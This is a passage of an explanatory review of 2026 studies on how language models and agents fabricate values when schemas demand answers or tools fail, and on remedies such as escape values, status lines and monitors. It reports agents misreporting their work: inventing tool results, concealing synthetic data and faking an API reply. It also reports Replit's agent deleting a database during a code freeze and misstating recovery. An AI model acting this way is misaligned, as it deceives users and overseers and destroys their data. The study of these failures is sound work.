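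Even so, the result for GPT-5.5 is a serious warning that a developer could test the rule with prose output, find that it works, and lose the benefit when a colleague adds a schema with required fields. But Usman did not report results for the instruction together with escape values, the combination a careful developer would use. The four failures therefore show that a model can follow the schema over the rule when it can't obey both, but they don't show that the rule fails when the schema allows null.

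### Avoiding fabrication by breaking the format

Haiku's fabrication rate with required fields was 0% because it refused in all 40 trials, explaining in prose why it could not complete the fields instead of filling in the form. Opus did the same in 39 of its 53 trials and fabricated in seven. Sonnet usually filled in the form.

Oddly, Haiku fabricated in 58% of trials when the schema offered an escape value and in none when it didn't, though it produced fewer broken outputs with the escape value.

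Usman calls the burden of such refusals the "refusal tax". Software that needs a completed form can't read a paragraph of explanation, so the refusal looks like a crash. An accounts department may tolerate a few refusals, but if many documents lack a required field, clerks will have to process most of them by hand. Only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both fabrication and broken output entirely.

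In a second test, on 20 support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed, Opus ignored the required fields and returned a small form of its own, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A program can recognise such a reply and send the ticket to a person.

None of the three Claude models fabricated anything about these tickets in any format. Sonnet had invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials, but it refused to invent a customer's complaint in all 20 trials. Usman suggests that training may discourage models more strongly from inventing what one person said than from characterising a crowd, but nobody has tested this. All four commercial models filled in every field correctly when they received the transcript, so general caution does not explain the refusals.

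### What happens when software enforces the schema

In the tests so far, the schema was requested but not enforced, so Haiku could answer in prose. Many extraction systems enforce it through constrained decoding, in which the software excludes every token that would break the schema before choosing the next token. If a field allows only "positive", "negative" or "mixed", the next token has to begin one of those words, however probable a refusal was.

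Usman ran five open models this way, with 40 trials each. Without an escape value, they fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials. When they could answer "insufficient evidence", all five still fabricated every time. Across the 200 trials, they never used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. They used it 12 times for a fourth field, on how controversial the post was. Qwen2.5 7B did so nine times and Llama 3.1 8B three times. The paper's text gives the total as 203 trials, but the rows of its table add up to 200.

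Usman concludes that the models noticed the escape value and avoided it wherever using it would have meant giving no answer. A simpler explanation is that the models took thousands of likes as a sign of approval, in which case they would enter "positive" whether or not an escape value was available. The same five models had described the crowd's reaction in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, where they were free to say that they lacked data. Likes are much weaker evidence of whether people disagreed, which would explain why the models used the escape value in the controversy field.

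Asking for a format can change a model's answers even if no software enforces the format. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that models lost about as much accuracy on reasoning tasks when the prompt only requested a format as when software also enforced it. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) found the same pattern for questions with many equally good answers. Asked to name a colour, Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean in ordinary chat but always did when the prompt requested JSON. Neither paper measured fabrication.

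Enforcing the schema should affect fabrication most in models that would otherwise break the format. Ferguson and colleagues note that a model with the schema only in its prompt can skip a difficult field or return null. Haiku's 40 refusals also depended on the schema not being enforced. Usman did not test the commercial models with enforcement, so Haiku's 0% may not hold under it. Anthropic's guide to structured outputs says that a safety refusal takes precedence over the schema, but it does not mention refusals made because the source lacks the information.

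### Why closed lists draw more fabrication

On the support tickets, GPT-5.5 invented content for some required fields more often than others. It invented a customer sentiment for all 20 tickets. For instance, it called one customer "frustrated" because the ticket had high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints for only three tickets and never invented a quote, writing instead that no quote was available.

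A model can write a disclaimer in a text field, but in a closed list it must choose one of the options given. On the Marlow invoice, a model could write "not stated" in a required text field for the purchase-order number. If the schema also required a tax category and offered only "standard", "reduced" and "zero", every permitted answer would be a claim that the invoice doesn't support. A required numeric field, such as the tax rate, can't hold a disclaimer either, though Usman didn't test any.

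Usman scores GPT-5.5 at 100% on these tickets because a ticket counts as fabricated if even one field is invented. Counted by field, the rate is 23 out of 60, or 38%. GPT-5.5 invented no quotes in these trials, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes the model as quoting "customers it never heard". The results also don't support treating lists with a minimum length as equally dangerous as closed lists, since GPT-5.5 invented complaints in 15% of trials and sentiments in 100%.

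Adding an escape value to a closed list doesn't always prevent a wrong choice. Kim and Jung (*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, 2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and let models answer "ABSTAIN" instead. The prompt warned that every option might be wrong and that a wrong choice would lose points. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 11.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 20.7% of the time. Some of these wrong choices could be ordinary miscalculations, but the rates were only slightly lower (10.2% and 19.4%) on questions that each model had consistently solved before.

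The wording of the instruction made a large difference. When the prompt mentioned only the penalty, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had previously solved. That fell to 9.1% when the prompt also warned that there might be no valid option. Changing the size of the penalty had almost no effect. For a closed list on an invoice, it is therefore worth telling the model that there may be no applicable category, as well as adding "not stated" to the list.

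Models can also choose the nearest option when the right one isn't listed. In *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), models searched for certified pre-owned cars with a tool whose description gave the vehicle's condition as "used or new". In all 23 searches, the models chose "used", although the tool accepted a separate value for certified cars. The error disappeared when the researchers listed every accepted value in the schema.

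### Do other tests agree?

Usman's study has limits. One person designed it and generated all the items from templates, in just two settings. The 40 posts all lack evidence in the same way, so a model that mishandles one will probably mishandle most of the others. Newer models have also replaced GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

Usman accessed the commercial models through their makers' coding tools, which may add hidden system prompts. He argues that such prompts could only have weakened the effect. That seems too confident, because a coding tool's prompt might well strengthen the effect by pushing a model to finish the task in the requested format.

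Usman also overstates how clearly the posts are unanswerable. A like is some evidence of approval, so calling the reaction "positive" is partly an inference, like inferring the United Kingdom from "Birmingham" and a pound sign. Inventing themes or a quote is much harder to defend.

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, De and Pavuluri (2026) used inputs with no such clue. People held one hand in cold or warm water while reading aloud neutral sentences such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks". Seven models then received a transcript and had to rate the speaker's pain from 1 to 10. The schema allowed a null score and had a separate field for abstaining. Three of the models also appear in Usman's study, and the table compares how often each one gave an unsupported answer despite having an escape value.

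| Model | Crowd's reaction, from like and reply counts (Usman) | Pain score, from a neutral sentence (De and Pavuluri) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | About 1% or less |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 9.3% |

These models can use an escape value. De and Pavuluri's instructions probably helped, because they all required the model to rely only on the transcript and some allowed it to abstain. The inputs probably mattered too, since a sentence about a canoe offers nothing to base a pain score on. A missing purchase-order number is a bit like both cases, because the invoice gives no clue to the number itself but has an invoice number that a model could copy.

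The prompt could also stop models from using the escape value. De and Pavuluri told models that a physician needed a rating immediately and that abstaining was not an option, though the schema still allowed null. The same model abstained in 18% to 100% of cases, depending on the message's wording. Under this pressure, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave confident scores 53% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 76%, while the other models did so at most 15% of the time.

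In *Padding to k*, the closest follow-up on ordinary documents, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open models to list items from 558 documents, such as the requests in an email or the medications in a case report. Some schemas required more entries than the document had items. The table shows how often the models listed too many entries when the minimum was three or five, and how often they listed anything from a document with no items when the minimum was one.

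| Schema | Too many entries | Entries from a document with no items |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Minimum shown in the prompt | 55.4% | 42.3% |
| Minimum enforced by software | 90.1% | 82.4% |
| Minimum enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 30.0% |

Allowing "N/A" removed the effect of the minimum on documents with no items and much of the effect on other documents. This contradicts Usman's conclusion that open models ignore escape values, at least for newer and larger models. The two smallest models, Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, mostly ignored "N/A", as they had in Usman's test. Barali and Paudel also instructed the models to use "N/A" for unavailable information, which may explain part of the improvement. They tested no closed models.

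Most of the extra entries were real text from the source documents. One email contained a single request, but the schema set a minimum of three. Qwen3.5 9B returned the request, another sentence from the email and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan". When the minimum was only shown in the prompt, nearly half of the extra entries would have passed a check that the text appears in the document.

When Qwen3.5 9B reasoned before answering, it padded over 80% of its lists, compared with about 45% without reasoning. Its reasoning usually included a statement that the document had too few items, but the model padded the list anyway.

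### Making room for missing values

Usman recommends an escape value in every required closed list, and Barali and Paudel advise against setting a minimum length when the document determines how many items there are. Both changes are easy to make. If a minimum has to stay, a developer can add a line saying that fewer items are fine. In Barali and Paudel's tests, that line removed the padding on average, but the share of real items that the models missed rose from 17.0% to 24.3%.

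Automatic retries can undo these precautions. When a form breaks the schema, many software libraries send it back to the model with an error message. When Barali and Paudel did this with lists that were shorter than the minimum, the share that ended up with too many entries rose from 14.0% to 78.3% for Kimi K3 and from 10.0% to 69.0% for Qwen3.5 9B. Retries could also undo a refusal like Haiku's, so it is safer to send the refusal to a person.

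Making a field optional helps only if the model leaves it out when it lacks the value. Li and colleagues gave models a search tool with twenty parameters for a task that needed three. Two models filled in one parameter in every call (58 of 58 and 67 of 67), although its value was not available to them. Five other models never filled it in.

Providers also limit how many fields can be blank. Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields per request, and at most 16 that accept more than one type, such as text or null. Its guide suggests making fields required where possible and having the model enter a default value, but this is risky in extraction unless the default is blank. The seven fields of the Marlow schema fit within these limits, but a schema for a long financial report would not. A developer can reduce the number of fields that need a second type by adding "not stated" as an option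 in each closed list.

OpenAI warns that its models always try to follow the schema, so they may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to it. It suggests telling the model to return empty values in that case. *Structured output generating meaningless data* reports that GPT-5.2, given much the same instruction, still invented invoice data from an empty input in OpenAI's test interface. The developer could not reproduce the problem through the API, which a real system would use. Running a few blank documents through the finished system, with its real schema and retry settings, would reveal such a difference before the system processes real invoices.

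## What do agents do when a file or tool gives them nothing usable?

In most of the tests so far, the model received its source in the prompt. An agent has to fetch the source itself, and that can fail. Suppose the agent processing Marlow's invoice searches the purchasing system for the missing purchase-order number. The system may return an error, or it may report success but return a blank, garbled characters or only half of the customer's orders. A result that reports success but contains no usable value is an unsignalled failure. Agents fabricate much more often after unsignalled failures than after error messages.

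### Failures that look like successes

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which every tool call fails. Each question asks for a value that only the tool can supply, such as the balance of an invented bank account. The model has to call the tool, and every retry returns the same useless result. The main results cover Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 questions. They exclude another 336 questions that asked for something the tool's description didn't offer, because a refusal there could be truthful.

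A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the replies. The paper calls a reply dishonest if it states a value without a warning, or if it declines but gives a false reason, such as claiming to have no access to account balances. The table compares a system prompt that only described the task with one that also told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Each percentage comes from 86 questions.

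| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies, task only | Dishonest replies, told to rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | 1.2% | 0% |
| Timeout | 1.2% | 0% |
| "Success", value redacted | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| "Success", value garbled | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| "Success", value outdated or unavailable | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| "Success", required field missing | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| "Success", no data | 5.8% | 8.1% |
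| "Success", cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |

With the second prompt, the model was honest after all 172 error messages and dishonest after 97 of the 516 unsignalled failures (19%). It stated a value in 96 of those 97 dishonest replies and gave a false reason for declining in the other.

However, the models didn't invent all of the 96 values. The researchers also count a reply as a fabrication if the model passes on the useless content as the answer, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!". A balance of "[REDACTED]" is unlikely to mislead a clerk, but accounting software might store it. Redacted and garbled values produced 59 of the 97 dishonest replies, and the paper doesn't separate the values the model passed on from those it made up. The rate of plausible invented values may therefore be well below the headline figures.

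Telling the model to rely on the tool raised the overall rate from 10.17% to 14.10% (from 70 to 97 replies). Like an instruction to use only the source, this instruction doesn't tell the model what to do when there is no value.

The size of the increase is uncertain. A more forceful version of the instruction produced a fabrication rate of 12.06%, lower than the ordinary version's, and the 95% intervals for the two prompts in the table overlap widely (5.9% to 15.1% and 8.1% to 20.8%). But the instruction also raised fabrication in the other three models tested, by 6 to 17 percentage points, so the increase is probably real.

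Many developers build agents with ready-made frameworks that come with their own prompts. Sethi and colleagues examined nine of these prompts and found that none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. With three of the prompts, Gemini was dishonest in 12% to 25% of replies, although the researchers tested two of the three with a different procedure.

All of these rates depend on the judge, a model from the same family as the one it graded. One person labelled 30 replies to check the judge. The two agreed on 94.4% of replies to the kind of question used in the main results, which fits 17 out of 18. With so few replies, the true agreement rate could be as low as 73%. This check is enough to trust the contrast between 0% and 45.3%, but not a difference of a few points between two prompts.

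### Naming a permitted failure state

The researchers then kept the instruction to rely on the tool and added one requiring the model to write a line before answering that gave the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. The model had to choose FAILED whenever the tool "did not return a usable value for what was asked". The table compares this with two instructions that told the model to check the tool's result but gave it nothing to write if the check failed.

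| Prompt | Dishonest replies, out of 688 |
|---|---|
| Rely on the tool's value | 14.10% |
| Rely on the value, and check it | 6.54% |
| Check the value, with no instruction to rely on it | 4.51% |
| Rely on the value, and write OK or FAILED first | 0.87% |

With the status line, 92 replies changed from dishonest to honest and one changed the other way, leaving six dishonest replies.

Naming a permitted failure state might work better than a ban because a ban rules out one reply without supplying another, while the user's question still calls for a value. The word FAILED gives the model a reply that satisfies its instructions, much as "insufficient evidence" did for GPT-5.5 in Usman's forms.

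Putting the status line first probably matters too. A model that begins with "The current balance is" is likely to continue with a number, but if it has already written FAILED, a number would contradict that line. The status line also requires the model to check the tool's result every time, whereas a general rule such as "do not fabricate" only works if the model detects that it is about to fabricate.

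The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it didn't include a plain ban. The status-line instruction also lists what counts as a failure, including errors, nulls, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. This list closely matches the failures in the test, so it may account for some of the improvement. It can't account for all of it, because it doesn't mention outdated or cut-off values. Those values caused 19 dishonest replies without the status line, and only six dishonest replies of any kind remained once it was added.

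The addition is three sentences long, although the paper's abstract describes it as one. It helped less in the framework prompts. CrewAI's rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on half of the subject areas. In the full test, LlamaIndex's rate fell from 13.41% to 3.56% and smolagents' from 12.06% to 5.81%. For the three other models, the paper reports only that an instruction to verify the result reduced fabrication, and that the reduction was significant in two of them. The 0.87% rate therefore applies only to one older model with one prompt.

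Software can also read the status line. When the model wrote FAILED, the judge found the rest of the reply honest at least 99.69% of the time. Of the replies without a status line, 46% to 49% were fabrications, so a developer should treat a missing line as a failure.

The study's most important gap is that every tool result was unusable, so a model that wrote FAILED every time would have scored perfectly. How often the status line makes a model reject a good value is unknown. A ban on invention made GPT-5 mini miss many facts in Balzac's novels, so developers should test the status line on working tools as well as broken ones.

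### When half the data is missing

Agents had a better chance of recovering in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), where they worked through 30 multi-step tasks with real files, databases and a small web server. The test system, RetryRealistic, made a tool call fail in one of nine ways, but each task had another route to the right answer, and some failures went away on a retry.

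| Agent | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |
| All 2,100 runs | 17.3% | 45.6% | 37.1% |

Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. When Haiku didn't find the right answer, it was about as likely to state a wrong one as to report failure.

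Here "fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported answer that the agent states as fact. One agent reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the right figure was $48,750. The tool had returned only half of the rows, and the agent added those correctly but had no basis for saying that the total covered all rows. Some of the 17.3% may be ordinary mistakes unrelated to the failed tool. The researchers also ran every task without a fault, but the paper doesn't give the share of wrong answers in those runs.

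Agents fabricated most often in runs designed to return incomplete data of this kind. They did so in 38.3% of these 324 runs, compared with 15.3% of runs where the system denied permission to read a file. The 38.3% probably understates the problem, because in 84 of the runs the fault couldn't degrade the tool's output (a single row, for example), and in another 17 the agent never made the call. If all of the fabrications came from the remaining 223 runs, the rate in those was 56%.

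Kaynar and colleagues separately tested how the content of a tool's result affects fabrication by varying the result at the same point in the same tasks. The fabrication rate was 35.2% when the tool returned misleading partial data, about 20% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it reported that the data was unavailable.

Sethi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about incomplete results, which led to dishonesty in only 3.5% of cases in their test. But those results were cut off before the requested value, so the gap was obvious, whereas half a list of sales looks just like a complete list. The two studies also differ on error messages. In Sethi and colleagues' test, Gemini was always honest after an error message when it had been told to rely on the tool. A model that needs one balance has nothing to build on when the lookup fails, while an agent in the middle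 of a longer task can construct an answer from other files and numbers.

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a rule against fabrication, a short clause that told the agents to report unavailable data and never to fabricate a value that didn't come from a tool. The table shows how often the agents fabricated.

| Fault | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
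| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
| Partial data | 38% | 40% |
| All nine faults | 17.3% | 13.7% |

The clause barely reduced correct answers, from 45.6% to 44.9%. It worked best when the agent had received an error message. It didn't help with partial data, because the agent hadn't detected that anything was missing. An agent can add up every row it received without detecting that it is breaking the rule. Partial data caused about a third of all fabrications without the clause and about 45% with it.

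The status line would probably have the same weakness, although nobody has tested it on this kind of failure. Half a list of sales is still readable and has the right fields, so a model could write "OK" by mistake.

Agents fabricated less when they reasoned before acting. Without that reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. In Barali and Paudel's lists, by contrast, reasoning made one model pad more often, but that model had to fill a schema that demanded extra entries, while the agents here were free to act on what they noticed.

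### Checking the answer against the tool outputs

If an agent can't be relied on to notice a problem, software can check its answer. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that does this in stages:

1. Code extracts the main values in the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate it.
3. For a sum, average or count, code recalculates the figure from the rows that the agent retrieved.
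4. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked.

After an objection, the agent can revise its answer once. The second model also watches the task as it runs and can step in after an error, for example to stop the agent from repeating a call that will never work.

| Outcome | No monitor | Monitor without stage 4 | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
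| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

The full monitor reduced fabrication in all four agents and raised correct answers in three. In the fourth, Haiku, fabrication fell by 6.9 percentage points, but correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The stage 3 code caused some of the losses because it misread tasks that asked for a converted total and rejected right answers. Without stage 4, the monitor prevented only slightly more fabrication than the prompt clause, but the agents gave many more correct answers than they had with the clause. Some of the full monitor's gains must come from the second model's advice during the task rather than the checks at the end.

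An early version of the monitor asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to right ones. The model couldn't tell whether an answer was correct, so it was better to base objections on code that compares numbers.

With partial data, the full monitor reduced fabrication only slightly, from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without stage 4, the rate was 40.7%. The monitor did not step in during 224 of the 324 runs because a shortened list produces no error message. The final checks also miss the mistake, because recalculating the $32,000 from the rows the agent received gives the same figure.

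Stage 1 is also lenient, because an answer needs only one real value to pass. On the Marlow invoice, an answer giving invoice number 4471 and purchase order PO-20931 would pass. Checking each field separately, as the quotation searches described earlier do, would be safer for extraction.

When data is partial, a better remedy is for the tool to report that something is missing. If the purchasing system returned "12 of 24 orders", ordinary code could compare the two numbers and stop the agent. Sethi and colleagues suggest turning failures that tools don't signal into explicit errors before they reach the model. This fits their finding that the model was almost always honest after an error.

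*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes a system of agents for Earth science. After a failed download, the agents had put random numbers in variables named as if they held a scientific model's output. A tool that can't reach its source must now return an error that names what is missing, and a program that inspects the agents' code stops any run that contains the random-number pattern. This program has stopped runs in practice, so the agents still sometimes try to make up data.

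The same system checks every reference an agent cites against the search results the agent received. In one literature review, 7 of the 21 article identifiers had never appeared in those results. A check on references would miss a different error, in which an agent stated that an inland city was about 392 kilometres from the nearest coast. The distance was roughly right but appeared nowhere in the agent's data. Like a 20% tax rate on the Marlow invoice, it came from the model's general knowledge, and a reader couldn't distinguish it from the measured figures.

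### Pressure to finish the report

A research agent usually has to produce a whole report, so it can fill a gap by inventing an entire dataset. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven models three tasks with too little data. In one, the agent had to recommend maintenance from a file of machine sensor readings that had nine column headings and no rows. In another, it had to forecast the year's electricity use from one week of data. The third task used ocean measurements with many blank temperature, salinity and pressure readings.

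Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows from the empty sensor file. It named four machines, gave their vibration and temperature, and drew up a maintenance schedule, without disclosing that the data was synthetic.

The standard prompt put strong pressure on the agents to finish. For example, it forbade "stopping or giving up due to errors, missing data, or uncertainty". The researchers ran each model on each task three times with this pressure and three times without it.

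| Result, out of 63 runs | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent generated synthetic data | 36 | 35 |
| Agent generated it and did not disclose it | 13 | 2 |

Removing the pressure made the agents much more open about synthetic data but hardly less likely to generate it. Most models did the same thing each time, so the 63 runs are not independent tests. Agents concealed synthetic data at least once in 7 of the 21 combinations of model and task with the pressure, and in 2 without it. The second figure depends on a loose definition of disclosure, because the researchers count three runs without the pressure as disclosed even though GLM-5 only partly disclosed its synthetic data.

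Yang and colleagues overstate their finding. They write in their abstract that all seven models generated synthetic data when data was missing, but their detailed results show that GPT-5.2 did so in none of its 18 runs. In the runs with pressure, no model generated data for the electricity forecast, presumably because a week of real figures was enough for a limited analysis. The six models other than GPT-5.2 generated data in every run of the other two tasks.

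They also conclude that the models have an inner tendency to complete tasks, which persists regardless of the prompt. The experiment doesn't establish this, because some pressure to finish seems to have remained. The first message still told the agent to work until the report was complete, and the agent couldn't mark the task as done without a report. It could leave with a "quit" command, but the command's description labeled that outcome a project failure, which made it a less inviting way out than a neutral FAILED line. The prompts also didn't ban fabrication, so the experiment doesn't show whether a ban would have stopped the agents from generating data.

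Another task in the benchmark is closer to document extraction. The agent had to turn rough laboratory notes on making copper nanoparticles into a procedure that someone else could follow. The notes marked some steps as "not fully written here". Kimi 2.5 Pro filled these gaps with a centrifuge speed of 4,000 revolutions per minute, ethanol to stop the reaction and details of the surrounding gas. It attributed the settings to a "literature correlation" that it had not carried out. In extraction, this is equivalent to replacing an explicit null with an invented value and a false source. A chemist who followed the procedure could be hurt.

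The word "executable" in the request may have encouraged this, since a procedure with gaps can't be carried out. But leaving the gaps visible would have let the chemist who wrote the notes fill them in. Across the three tasks of this type, the researchers themselves marked 5 of 21 runs as clear misconduct and another 8 as flawed. They didn't measure how well their markings agreed.

Agents can also fake the output of a tool they don't have. One task required the agent to use a particular Claude model to analyse interviews, but gave it no key for Anthropic's API. Qwen3.5 made up an API reply, including a message identifier and usage figures, and reported the analysis as if the call had succeeded. A checker that looked only for a saved reply would have accepted the made-up one.

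Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) saw similar behaviour in *PRBench*, where agents tried to reproduce the results of 30 physics papers. In several tasks, the agent's simulation failed and the agent filled the output files with fitted curves or fixed numbers, although the instructions explicitly prohibited hardcoded outputs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually drift from early instructions during long tasks, which would fit the decline in rule-following that Nepal and colleagues saw in career conversations. But they don't report how often this happened, and they did not test whether repeating the ban later would help.

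Disclosing a limitation helps only if someone reads the disclosure and the conclusions change accordingly. Yang and colleagues note that agents often listed limitations in one section and left the main findings unchanged. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case where Claude Sonnet 5 simulated 400 farmers to compare private buyers with cooperatives. The agent had set payment reliability to 0.72 for private buyers and 0.9 for cooperatives, so the simulation was bound to favour the cooperatives. The agent stated this plainly in its own review but still presented the difference as a result in the finished paper.

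### System cards and reports from real use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes how the company tested the model, including with missing inputs. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card, the model scored 93.8% on a test with missing context, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier model. On a related test involving capabilities it lacks, it scored 84.8%, up from 61.8%. Earlier models often wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result, while Mythos Preview reported that it had no such tool and offered an alternative. If the scores are shares of honest replies, it still failed in about 6% of cases with missing context and 15% with a missing capability.

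OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. That figure isn't specific to fabrication. OpenAI says on its product page that the model uses context to fill in routine gaps and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. These categories can overlap in document extraction, where a missing purchase-order number looks like a routine gap but can change the outcome.

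Users have also reported invented tool results in everyday work. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an unofficial page, collects complaints that the coding agent described output from commands that had never run. In one case, the agent had started several commands at once, some were cancelled, and the batch appeared to return nothing. This resembles the failures in the experiments, which also gave the agent no sign that something had gone wrong. The complaints are anecdotes and don't show how often this happens.

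The best-known case is from July 2025, when Replit's agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) and acknowledged complaints about a "code freeze", a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

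The claim that the agent also invented user records has weaker support. The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025) and Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) both attribute the figure of about 4,000 fictional users to Lemkin. In his quoted post, Masad confirms the deletion but doesn't mention invented users. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident summary written by AI, adds that the agent fabricated data to cover up its error, but a list of fake users can't establish that motive. The summary describes the agent as ignoring an instruction not to alter code, so the case is weak evidence about rules against fabrication.

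Another false statement in the incident is better documented. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the database wouldn't work, but he then recovered the data. According to SFist (2025), Replit confirmed that a backup had restored the database and attributed the agent's statement to hallucination.
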